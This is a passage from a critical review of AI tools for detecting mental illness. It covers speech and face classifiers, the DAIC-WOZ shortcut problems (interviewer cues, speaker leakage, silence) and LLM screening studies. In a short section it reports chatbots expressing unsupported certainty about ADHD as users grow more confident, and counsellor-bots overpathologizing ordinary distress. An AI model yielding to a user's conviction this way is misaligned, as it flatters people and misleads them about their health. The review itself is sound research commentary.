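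The signs are the same in every row, so measuring them more precisely can't decide between the explanations. A single video call provides almost none of the information in the right-hand column unless somebody asks for it. More than one explanation can also be true at once, because depression is common in people with Parkinson's disease. Some antipsychotic drugs also cause a still face and stiffness much like those of Parkinson's.

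If the software reports low mood when Mr B's mood is fine, it has misinterpreted his face. If it correctly reports slowed movement but attributes it to depression when the cause is Parkinson's disease, it has misattributed the symptom. After either error, he might be prescribed an antidepressant when he needs to see a neurologist.

Some made-up numbers show why this problem rarely appears in published results. Suppose 1,000 people like Mr B call a clinic:

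| Group | People | Show the still face and slow, quiet speech |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 100 | 30 |
| Parkinson's disease without depression | 20 | 14 |
| Sedating medicine without depression | 60 | 18 |
| None of these | 820 | 41 |
| Total | 1,000 | 103 |

Only 30 of the 103 people with the signs, or 29%, have depression. Most such studies instead recruit people with depression and healthy people like those in the last group. With 100 of each, the signs would appear in 30 of the depressed people and 5 of the healthy ones, so 86% of the people with the signs would have depression. The percentage is higher because these studies leave out most other causes of the signs.

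Wearable devices have the same difficulty. A wristband that reports stress whenever heart rate and sweating rise would log a stressful event when its owner runs for a bus. Adding a motion sensor would remove that error, but coffee, a fever, a hot room and good news would still raise the readings. According to Barrett and colleagues, heart rate, sweating and similar measures do not distinguish one emotion from another reliably or specifically. The wristband detects arousal, which its developers have interpreted as stress.

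Barrett and colleagues recommend describing facial movements without naming an emotion, for example by writing "scowl" instead of "expression of anger". For Mr B, the software could justifiably report that his face moved little and that he spoke slowly and quietly. A clinician would still find this useful and could then ask why.

### Speech and depression in multiple sclerosis

In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) tested a speech classifier on people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease that damages the central nervous system. About half of people with MS have depression at some point in their lives. MS also often affects speech, which can become slow, harsh or slurred. The researchers expected classifiers to struggle with this group because some MS speech resembles depressed speech.

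The researchers trained their models on 135 English speakers from DAIC-WOZ, the set of recorded interviews with PHQ-8 labels. They then tested them on 44 other DAIC-WOZ speakers and on 50 German-speaking Swiss patients with MS, who had described the weather and recalled a neutral memory. They measured performance by unweighted average recall, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. The best model scored 66%. A later version using only the voice features that differed most between the groups in training scored 74%. The paper's abstract presents these figures as evidence that the models can detect depressive mood in people with MS.

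Both figures pool the 50 patients with MS and the 44 general speakers, so they don't apply to people with MS alone. Only 4 of the 50 patients had depressive mood, compared with 13 of the 44 others.

The published results suggest that the 74% model missed all four MS patients with depressive mood. The model used scores from software that rates how positive or negative a voice sounds. A model of the same type, with the same training data, found all 13 people with depressive mood among the general speakers alone, and 13 of 17 in the pooled group. If both results came from the same trained model, as the description of the two tests suggests, the four people it missed were the MS patients. An earlier version without feature selection fits the same pattern, finding 11 of 13 and then 11 of 17. Four people are too few to prove much, but these results don't support the claim that the method works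 in MS.

The data also show no obvious sign of the false alarms that Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues feared MS speech would cause. By the same arithmetic, the model wrongly flagged about 9 of the 46 MS patients without depressive mood, compared with 13 of the 31 general speakers. This is not reassuring, because most of the patients had minimal disability and many of them may have spoken normally. The team also rescaled the voice measurements separately within each dataset, which would have removed much of the difference if the MS group as a whole spoke more slowly than the English speakers. A clinic scoring one new patient would have no group to adjust against.

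The reference standard, a questionnaire score, is also weak. The MS patients completed the Beck Depression Inventory-II, which asks about tiredness and concentration, and MS itself can affect both. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of MS from those of language and recording conditions. A fair test would need many patients with obvious speech problems, both with and without depression, interviewed in one language.

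### When the words are right and the meaning is wrong

Text should be the easiest sign to measure, because the software has the exact words. But the sign that matters is what the writer meant by them, and the two can differ. Some invented examples:

- **Sarcasm.** "Slept two hours again, living the dream." The phrase is cheerful and the writer is complaining about insomnia, so a program that adds up positive words misses a symptom.
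- **Quoted lyrics.** A teenager posts a line about wanting to disappear from a song she likes. The words are the songwriter's.
- **Negation.** "I'm not hopeless, just tired." A keyword search for "hopeless" finds a symptom that the writer has denied.
- **Idioms of distress.** These are the stock phrases people use for suffering. "My nerves are shot" can mean a bad week or months of anxiety, depending on the speaker and the community.

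Simple keyword programs are likely to get all four wrong. Modern LLMs make fewer literal mistakes. In the Korean cancer interviews, the models misjudged indirect signs of emotion far more often than they misunderstood a patient's literal words. Transcripts also omit tone of voice, which listeners often use to recognise sarcasm.

### The 555-interview study

Most research on LLM diagnosis has not involved real conversations with new patients. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* identified 29 studies of screening and diagnosis. Fourteen analysed existing records or transcripts, 13 used written case descriptions, and only 2 followed people forward in time.

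*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) analysed existing interviews, but its reference standard was unusually strong because each of the 555 participants had a SCID with a trained clinician. In a separate interview, participants talked about what they had done the day before, a very positive event, a very negative event, a time they felt supported and a time they felt rejected. Nobody asked them directly about symptoms. Five LLMs (LLaMA 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini) then read each transcript and, for one condition at a time, wrote a two- or three-sentence rationale and answered yes or no. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

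Accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. The next table compares each condition's best and worst model with a program that always answers "no" for the three specific conditions and "yes" for any disorder.

| Condition | People who had it | Same answer for everyone | Lowest model accuracy | Highest model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 150 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Major depression | 81 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
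| PTSD | 125 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Any current disorder | 286 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The study's best score, 0.86 for depression, is one point higher than a model would get by never diagnosing depression. For anxiety, every model scored lower than it would have by always answering "no".

This is why Zhu and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which gives no credit for repeating the commoner answer. With TP for correctly flagged people, TN for correctly unflagged people, FP for false alarms and FN for missed cases, the formula is:

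MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means every answer is right, 0 means the answers are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every answer is wrong. In the invented clinic, 15 correct flags, 16 false alarms, 5 missed cases and 64 correct negatives give an MCC of (960 − 80) ÷ 1,850, or about 0.48. A program that always answers "no" scores 0 by convention.

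The five models scored between 0.16 and 0.38, so they did pick up something real from stories about firefighting and family trips, but the relationship was weak to moderate. Part of the difficulty is that someone with PTSD who is asked about yesterday may describe mowing the lawn, and no reader could find a symptom in that.

### Results for men and women

All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women:

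| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The models' higher accuracy for men doesn't by itself show that they detect depression better in men. Accuracy depends heavily on how many of the men and women had depression, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. Depression is roughly twice as common in women. If the 81 cases here were 27 men and 54 women, a program that always answered "no" would be right for about 90% of the men and 81% of the women, which is almost exactly GPT-4.1 Mini's gap. LLaMA 3's larger gap is harder to explain this way. Sensitivity and specificity for each sex would show whether the models perform differently for men and women with the same diagnosis.

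The paper describes the sex differences for the other conditions as smaller and less consistent. Its appendix partly contradicts this for anxiety, where GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.80 for men and 0.64 for women, a bigger gap than it had for depression.

### Why a written rationale does not show how a model decided

Zhu and colleagues also tried to find out why the models missed cases. They counted keywords in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales that referred to symptoms, impaired functioning, or protective factors such as coping and social support. They then compared the counts for people whose disorder the model had detected with the counts for people whose disorder it had missed.

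Missed cases often had more symptom words than detected ones, averaging 6.34 against 4.67 for PTSD and 4.20 against 3.52 for anxiety. Missed anxiety cases also had more protective words, 1.28 against 0.74. Protective words were more frequent in missed cases of the other conditions too, but those differences were not statistically significant. For depression, the clearest difference was that missed cases mentioned impaired functioning less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the symptoms but then gave them less weight because the person seemed to be coping.

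That may be right, and it would be a serious fault in a screening tool, since many people with PTSD hold down jobs and have supportive families. But the keyword method has a problem with negation. The paper's example of a rationale concludes that there are no clear reports of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness, or functional impairment". Low mood, anhedonia (the loss of interest or pleasure) and hopelessness are all on the symptom list, and the paper describes no step for excluding denials. A rationale that rules out symptoms one by one could therefore score high for symptom evidence.

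Another result fits this explanation. For anxiety, depression and PTSD, the more symptom words a rationale contained, the less likely the model was to answer "yes". One would expect this if many of the words were used to deny symptoms rather than report them. The protective list includes "therapist" and "counseling", although being in treatment hardly suggests that a person is well.

Better counting would not fully solve the problem, because a rationale is only more text from the model. An LLM writes what plausibly comes next, and a plausible explanation for "no" mentions coping and family support, whatever actually led to that answer. In this study the model wrote the rationale before the answer, so its wording could have influenced the answer. But it is still unclear why the model wrote that rationale and not another. The person's cheerful tone or job might have influenced the rationale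 without being mentioned in it.

Zhu and colleagues accept this limit, and say that their analysis describes what the model wrote, not how it processed the transcript. Researchers could test whether support affects the answer by deleting the passage about a supportive wife and running the model again. If "no" becomes "yes" for many people, support does lower the model's estimate. If the answer never changes, the support that the model mentioned did not affect it.

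### Ordinary distress labelled as illness

Several recent studies examine the opposite of a missed case, in which an LLM treats normal unhappiness as a symptom or a disorder.

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, asked 321 people to rate 1,198 Reddit posts for distress (none, mild, or moderate or greater). The posts came from forums for groups such as veterans, mothers and fathers. Some raters belonged to the group and knew which forum a post came from, while others read it without context. The researchers used the majority view of the raters who belonged to the group as the reference standard and compared LLMs with it.

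Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, agreed with the community on only 31% to 44% of posts where it saw little or no distress. Most of the errors were overestimates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also exaggerated distress in these posts, but Claude Opus 4 was more conservative, so LLMs do not inevitably do this. Missing context does not explain the tendency, because the human raters who lacked context overestimated distress in 18% of cases and underestimated it in 19%.

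These results are limited evidence about illness because the reference standard is readers' judgments, and some of the writers may have been more distressed than they sounded. Aquilina and colleagues also selected most of the posts for emotional language, which they note could have made the overestimation look worse. Telling the models which community a post came from reduced the overestimates but sometimes produced underestimates instead.

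The labels in some benchmarks contain the same confusion. *Evaluation of large language models on mental health* tested 15 models on detecting depression in Reddit posts translated into Chinese, and accuracy ranged from 45% to 77%. But the posts came from Dreaddit, a dataset whose creators had labelled them for stress. A model that correctly classified a stressed person as not depressed would have been marked wrong.

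Mistaking ordinary experience for a symptom can become more serious in a conversation. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for LLMs acting as counsellors, calls this overpathologizing and grades it by severity. In milder cases, the counsellor speculates that an everyday experience is typical of certain personality disorders. In more serious cases, it uses one suspected disorder to explain a range of unrelated difficulties. In the most serious cases, it recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on very little evidence.

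Users can push a chatbot in this direction themselves. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, wrote 24 scenarios about adults who wonder whether they have ADHD. In eight the condition was plausible, in eight there was too little evidence, and in eight something else, such as lack of sleep, explained the problem better. Each scenario had two versions that began with the same message. In one, the user then gave clinically useful facts. In the other, the user reported a positive online screening test, identified with ADHD content on social media, grew more certain and finally asked for confirmation. A positive screening result is weak evidence. In primary-care data that Qin and colleagues cite, only about 12% to 22% of people who screened positive on a common ADHD questionnaire had the condition.

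In 1,440 replies from July and August 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao were more likely to express unsupported certainty about ADHD when the user's confidence rose than when the user supplied real evidence. The effect was clearest when the evidence was insufficient or another explanation remained plausible. When the user supplied useful facts, the replies generally shifted in the right direction.

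The confident user also wrote longer messages and, by the last one, had mentioned ADHD about six times, compared with about once for the other user. This repetition could explain some of the effect. The distinction between confidence and repetition hardly matters for someone asking a chatbot about procrastination, because people who are sure they have ADHD tend to keep bringing it up.

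## Models that learn the recording or the interviewer instead of the illness

Some models predict the label without using anything the patient said or did. They rely on something else in the data and can still score very well.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the illness. If a research team records depressed patients in a quiet clinic and healthy volunteers in an office with a humming air conditioner, a classifier could sort the recordings perfectly by the hum. Researchers call this reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the people who questioned it.

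A follow-up question to the patient can correct a misinterpretation of a real sign, but it can't correct a classifier that has learned the hum in its recordings. Testing would usually miss the problem too, because researchers hold back part of the same dataset for testing, and those recordings also contain the hum. The team would find out only when somebody tried the classifier on recordings from elsewhere.

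### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

Much of the research on detecting depression from speech relies on DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews from the collection introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014). An animated character called Ellie interviews each participant. Ellie looks automatic, but a person in another room chooses her lines, so the name includes WOZ, for "Wizard of Oz". She has 191 lines, from general questions about sleep to "uh huh" and "I'm sorry".

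The DAIC-WOZ dataset contains 189 sessions averaging 16 minutes, according to *DAIC-WOZ Database*, a web page of the University of Southern California institute that distributes the data. The participants were US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. Of the 189 participants, 56 met the dataset's proxy for depression, a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more.

An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews, 66 of them with people who count as depressed. According to USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, a person controlled Ellie in some of these sessions and software did in the others.

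DAIC-WOZ is one of the few clinical interview datasets open to researchers, and papers had cited it more than 1,000 times by 2024. A shortcut in this dataset can therefore inflate results across the field.

### The interviewer's questions

Several teams had reported better results when they gave their models Ellie's lines as well as the participants' answers, and they thought her questions gave useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) checked this in *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the dataset. They used a Longformer, which is a language model for long documents, and a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in. They trained one version of each on only the participants' words and another on only Ellie's, then tested all four on 35 people, 12 of them depressed.

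The scores are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for depressed people and the F1 for everyone else. The F1 for one group is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), abbreviated as in the MCC formula. The error counts in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Words it used | Macro F1 | Errors among 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 5 |
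| Graph network | Participant's | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 4 |

The graph network's advantage with Ellie's words amounts to one person, so these results don't show that her lines are the better evidence. It is surprising that they are evidence at all, because her script is supposed to make the interviews consistent.

The explanation is in Ellie's follow-up questions. She asks participants whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped, so a model that sees only her lines can infer their answer. The graph network gives each word a probability of depression, which let Burdisso and colleagues trace its evidence. Most of it came from one stretch in the second half of the interview, when Ellie asks about past mental-health problems. A Longformer trained on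 only the second half of her lines scored 0.84, the same as with all of them, while one trained on only the first half scored 0.60.

This cue is more relevant than the hum of an air conditioner, because people with a past diagnosis are more likely to be depressed now, and a clinician would want to know about it. But the 0.88 is not evidence that software can detect depression in conversation, since the model had no access to what the participant said. Such a tool would also be worst at finding people who don't yet have a diagnosis, which is the purpose of screening.

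Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 controls. On ANDROIDS, the Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. This is odd because the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible, and the most predictive questions were ordinary ones about family, work and the past week. The interviewers may have known, or been able to tell, who was a patient and spoken to patients differently. If so, the model was detecting the interviewer's opinion. Transcription errors could also affect the comparison, because speech-recognition software produced the ANDROIDS and E-DAIC transcripts. One E-DAIC transcript has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that such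 software often outputs when nobody is speaking.

The interviewer effect is much less clear on data that wasn't used to choose the models. All the DAIC-WOZ scores above come from its development set, which Watawana and colleagues also used to pick the best version of each model. On the official test set of 47 people, the graph network scored 0.62 with Ellie's words and 0.59 with the participant's. The Longformer did worse with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participant's (0.68). On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's.

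A program that always answered "not depressed" would have a macro F1 of about 0.41 on either test set. The Longformer trained on E-DAIC participants did no better. The other test scores were higher than 0.41, but by much less than the development scores suggested.

### The speaker's voice

A classifier can also score well by recognising the person. Researchers often cut each interview into short clips to get more training examples. In DAIC-WOZ, all of a participant's clips share one label. If some of those clips are in the training data and others are in the test data, which is called speaker leakage, a model that recognises the voice can repeat the label from training, whether or not the voice sounds depressed.

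Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured its effect on DAIC-WOZ. Simply adding clips from the test speakers to the training data would not be a fair test, because the model would also have more data to learn from. They kept the amount the same:

1. They set aside 38 of the 189 participants and divided each one's clips into two halves. One half, 714 clips in total, was the test set for every model.
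2. They trained one version of each model on 5,117 clips from the other 151 participants, so that every voice in the test was new.
3. They trained another version on 4,403 of those clips plus the remaining 714 clips from the 38 test participants, which again makes 5,117.

The two versions differed only in whether the model had already encountered the test voices. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a general speech model, was 97.65% accurate with familiar voices and 58.74% accurate with new ones. After training on the familiar voices, the model could also identify which of the 38 people was speaking in 90.95% of the clips, compared with 2.63% by guessing.

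Yeh and colleagues then tried to remove the speaker's identity with adversarial training. They added a second classifier to identify the speaker, and trained the model to make that classifier fail while keeping the depression classifier working. Accuracy on new voices rose from 58.74% to 62.36%, but adversarial training helped only three of the six models they tried it on and hurt the other three, including the most accurate one. It also didn't fully remove identity. With familiar voices, the wav2vec 2.0 model still identified the speaker correctly 67.25% of the time and scored 94.78% for depression.

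The results on new voices look even worse compared with a trivial guess. One model scored exactly 54.76% (391 of the 714 clips) on both familiar and new voices, and its F1 score is also exactly what a model would get by giving every clip the same answer. So 58.74% is only four percentage points better than ignoring the audio. The best model reached 70.31% on new voices, which suggests that something in a voice carries over from one person to another. But the clips came from only 38 people, and 70.31% was the best of 12 results, so the true figure is probably lower.

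Several published models have a reported accuracy above 90% on DAIC-WOZ. Speaker leakage could account for some of these scores, but Yeh and colleagues did not re-run the models to find out which.

Leakage can be a problem even in a clinic that sees the same patients repeatedly, where the software would have processed their voices before. A model that recognises the patient and not the illness would keep reporting depression after the patient gets better. DAIC-WOZ cannot show how often this would happen, because each participant has only one interview.

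In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) measured the pitch, pitch range, loudness and duration of people's words. They used DAIC-WOZ and 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 World Trade Center responders, who also rated their PTSD symptoms each day. The team checked whether each measure was consistent for the same person before looking at the symptom scores. This let them distinguish measures unrelated to illness from measures that were too noisy to show a relationship.

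The measures were very consistent, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.996 between the two halves of a person's speech. But no measure had a correlation above 0.15 with the severity of depression or PTSD. Across each responder's better and worse days in the diaries, the correlations were 0.04 or less.

The voice may still contain information about depression. The study covered four simple measures, and a neural network can use many others. Its statistical tests ruled out a correlation of 0.20 or more in DAIC-WOZ, but earlier research on single voice features has typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so a weak link is still possible. The results help explain why speaker leakage is so powerful, since these measures contain plenty of stable information about who is speaking and very little about how ill they are.

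### Classifying silence

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested whether a classifier can work without the participant's speech. Earlier research had detected Alzheimer's disease in a well-known dataset with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings. For five datasets, including the 275 E-DAIC interviews, Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on the full recordings, on only the first second, and on only the stretches where software detected no speech. The first second of an E-DAIC interview usually contains no speech, and when someone does speak, it is often the experimenter.

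They report weighted F1. Like macro F1, it combines the F1 for depressed people and the F1 for everyone else, but it weights each by the size of the group. The table shows the E-DAIC scores for three ways of turning sound into numbers:

| Features | Full interview | First second | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE (6,373 acoustic measures) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| eGeMAPS (88 acoustic measures) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
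| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Models seem to detect depression almost as well from silence as from speech, but these scores should be compared with a baseline. In E-DAIC, 209 of the 275 people (76%) are not depressed. A program that always answers "not depressed" has an F1 of 0 for depressed people and 0.86 (418 ÷ 484) for the rest, so its weighted F1 is about 0.66 (0.76 × 0.86).

With ComParE, silence matched the full interview mainly because neither beat a constant answer. With eGeMAPS, the full interview beat a constant answer and silence did not, as one would expect if speech mattered, but the first second did just as well as the full interview. On the original recordings, only wav2vec 2.0 beat the constant answer using silence, by 0.08. Jouaiti and Ma repeated the tests after filtering out background noise. Silence then scored 0.72 with ComParE, 0.60 with eGeMAPS and 0.69 with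 wav2vec 2.0, and two of these three scores beat the constant answer.

These margins are small. The test group was about a fifth of the participants, or some 55 people, so a few people could account for the difference. The baseline also depends on how many people in the group are depressed. In the official E-DAIC test set, for example, 70% are not depressed, and giving everyone the same answer would score only 0.57. The identical scores for the first second and the full interview are also suspicious. Jouaiti and Ma take them as a sign that the cue runs through the whole recording, but an error in processing the audio could also produce them.

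The evidence is stronger for other disorders. In a Spanish dataset of 54 speakers with Parkinson's disease and 58 without, giving every speaker the same label would get a weighted F1 of only about 0.35. Classifiers using ComParE features scored 0.72 on the full recordings and 0.71 on silence alone, even though all the speakers were reportedly recorded with the same equipment under the same conditions. In a dataset of people who stutter, a classifier identified the recording location from silence with a score of 0.89.

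A silent stretch can still include the patient's sighs and breathing, and a microphone that adjusts its own volume may amplify the room noise when somebody speaks quietly. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that their test does not identify the cue or show that all of the performance comes from shortcuts. The same test could show whether the phone line contributes to the score from a voice tool like Kintsugi's.

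### Mixing datasets

Combining several small datasets can stop a model from relying on the noise of one room, but it can also create a new shortcut. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 100 recordings come from depressed people, compared with 10 of a community survey's 100. A program that recognised only where each recording came from could give every hospital recording the higher score. Its AUC would be 0.74, even though it had learned nothing about depression.

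Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, worked out a formula for this. It considers every possible pair of one depressed and one non-depressed person:

AUC from the dataset alone = (pairs where the depressed person's dataset has the higher rate of depression + half of the pairs where the rates are equal) ÷ all pairs

The formula gave an AUC of 0.697 on five datasets, including part of DAIC-WOZ, with 590 speakers of English, Italian and Mandarin. The rate of depression ranged from 11% to 52% across the datasets. Speech models could easily use these differences, because a simple classifier using the models' output identified the right dataset for at least 97.5% of speakers.

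Polak and colleagues then tested how well six sets of speech features could detect depression itself. When they mixed the datasets and tested on speakers who weren't in the training data, the AUC was between 0.63 and 0.73. When they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, it fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The higher scores in the mixed test can't come from models recognizing speakers they were trained on, since all the test speakers were new.

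Two further experiments gave different estimates of how much of that gap comes from the different rates of depression. In the first, the researchers dropped participants until 19% of each dataset was depressed. For one speech model, the gap between the mixed and the held-out test shrank from 0.206 to 0.023, while dropping a similar number of people without changing the rates left it at 0.209. In the second, they shuffled the depression labels within each dataset, so the models could learn only the rates, and the gap was only 0.06. Models can use the rates as a shortcut, but the rest of the gap could come from other differences between the datasets, such as language or whether people were reading aloud or answering questions.

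### Antipsychotic trials and the dispute over them

Besides learning shortcuts, models can fail on new people because they overfit, which means they fit chance patterns in a small dataset. A well-known example in psychiatry involves predicting treatment results rather than diagnosis. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,513 schizophrenia patients. Their models used 217 facts about each patient at the start to predict whether the patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. The scores are balanced accuracy, also called unweighted average recall, so guessing gives 0.50.

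| How they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 |
| On patients held back from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On a different trial | 0.54 |
| On one trial after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Only 3 of the 20 models tested on a different trial did better than chance. All five trials used the same symptom scale and had similar designs, so ordinary clinics would probably differ more from one another than these trials did. Chekroud told Psychiatric News that many such models are "good at predicting the past" (*Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*).

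Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the patients in the trials may have been too different, that the trials may not have collected the right data, or that the outcomes may depend too much on the setting. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed instead that the models had too many useless inputs for the number of patients. They collected 18 trials from the same archive, predicted the same outcome from only 33 inputs, and mixed patients from different trials so that differences between trials could not cause a failure. Then they added random numbers as extra inputs to match the number in the earlier study. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for one type of model and from 0.58 to 0.54 for another, which reproduces most of the original failure.

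A combination of five models, trained on 4,384 patients with the 33 inputs, reached 0.68 on three trials it had never used. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) also had some success when they trained models on 594 people with long-standing schizophrenia and tested them on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then did the reverse. Balanced accuracy for remission was 63.5% and 65.7%.

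Models of treatment outcomes can work on new patients, but they are still far from accurate, and part of what they predict may be obvious. Remission here means that the main symptoms are mild at follow-up, which is easier to achieve for someone whose symptoms were fairly mild to begin with. Coutts and colleagues' models were much worse at predicting patients' percentage improvement, which a doctor choosing a drug needs to know, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.20 in the other group of patients.

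### Evidence that a signal comes from the illness

None of these studies rules out signs of depression in speech, faces or words. A model trained only on participants' words did better on the DAIC-WOZ test set than giving every participant the same answer, and one speech model scored 70% on new voices. The harder question is what developers should have to show before anyone accepts that their model detects the illness.

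Models should at least be tested on new people, and those people should come from a different clinic. The rooms, microphones and interviewers will be different there, so a shortcut that worked in the first clinic will usually fail. Most psychiatric models are never tested this way. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews in which only 20.0% and 29.9% of studies had validated their models on outside data.

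Some models retain modest accuracy on data from a different project. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) reports what happened when researchers trained models on facial data from either a German trial or E-DAIC and tested them on the other. Predictions of depression severity failed almost completely. Predictions of whether a person was depressed held up better, with an AUC of up to 0.65 for models trained on the German data. The two projects had different participants, tasks and countries, so the remaining signal is unlikely to come from a quirk of one recording setup. But 0.65 was the best of several results, and a clinic could not rely on it for an individual patient. Models trained on E-DAIC also often put every German participant in the same category.

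*Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports higher figures for speech. Models trained on English datasets mostly scored a weighted F1 above 0.70 or 0.80 on other datasets for Alzheimer's disease and depression, but transfer between languages was poor. As with the silence test, these scores need to be compared with a constant answer, because a model that always answered "not depressed" would score 0.58 on DAIC-WOZ.

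A model can pass a test on outside data without detecting depression. If depressed volunteers in both datasets were older than the healthy ones, a model that estimated age would pass. Developers can check for this by testing how well a simple model predicts the label from only the facts that might be confused with illness, such as age, sex and recording site. The speech model would have to do clearly better than the simple one. It should also do worse when developers remove the patient's speech. If it scores as well on silence or on the interviewer's lines, its score is not evidence that it detects depression in the patient's speech.

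A speech model can also be tested against a separate measure of the illness. Tao and colleagues compared their model's predictions with brain markers of emotional dysregulation, which they say no earlier study had done. A match is convincing only if it also holds among the depressed people alone. When patients and healthy volunteers are pooled, any two measurements that differ between the groups will correlate, even if one of them only reflects which microphone was used.

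Following the same person through illness and recovery, on the same device, is the hardest test for a model to pass with a shortcut. The voice and the microphone stay the same, so a model that relied on either would give the same answer throughout. If the score falls as people recover but not in people who stay ill, it most likely tracks the illness. The World Trade Center diaries came close to this design, with up to 90 days of recordings per person. The four voice measures did not track the responders' PTSD symptoms from day to day, or the changes between each person's earliest and latest recordings.

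## Confusing disorders that share symptoms

A model that detects real signs of illness can still name the wrong illness. Low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating occur in major depression, bipolar disorder, PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and schizophrenia, so a list of someone's current symptoms often fits several diagnoses. Deciding between them, which clinicians call differential diagnosis, usually depends on the patient's history, such as which symptom came first, how long each one lasted and what happened years ago.

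### Two rules that depend on the past

Take an invented patient, Ms C, who is 34. For six weeks she has had seven of the nine DSM symptoms of depression, and she can't work. That is enough for major depressive disorder unless one of the DSM's exclusions applies, such as a past manic or hypomanic episode. A manic episode is at least a week of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy (less if the person needs hospital treatment), along with symptoms such as racing thoughts, hardly needing sleep or reckless spending. Hypomania is milder and need last only four days. Ms C's diagnosis therefore depends on what she says about her past:

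- If she has never had such a period, she has major depressive disorder.
- If she once slept three hours a night for ten days, talked too fast to follow and spent her savings, she has bipolar I disorder.
- If she once had five days of unusual energy and confidence that her friends noticed but that did her no harm, she has bipolar II disorder.
- If the energetic period lasted only two days, the diagnosis goes back to major depressive disorder.

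Her symptoms today are the same in all four versions, but the right treatment may differ, because an antidepressant taken alone can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder. She may not mention an energetic week she enjoyed unless someone asks about it.

Schizoaffective disorder combines psychosis (hallucinations or delusions) with episodes of depression or mania. Severe depression can also involve psychosis, and people with schizophrenia can become depressed. The DSM separates the three mostly by timing. Schizoaffective disorder requires at least two weeks of psychosis without a mood episode, and mood episodes must also take up most of the illness. Here are three invented patients who have each been ill for 40 weeks:

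| Depressive episode | Hallucinations and delusions | Psychosis without depression | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–40 | Weeks 11–40 | None | Major depression with psychotic features |
| Weeks 1–30 | Weeks 11–40 | 10 weeks | Schizoaffective disorder |
| Weeks 11–16 | Weeks 1–40 | 34 weeks | Schizophrenia |

A clinician who met the three patients in week 12 would find all of them depressed and hearing voices. By taking a careful history, the clinician would learn that the third patient is different, because his psychosis began ten weeks before his depression. The clinician could not yet tell the other two apart, because their diagnoses depend on what happens after week 30.

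### MentalBench

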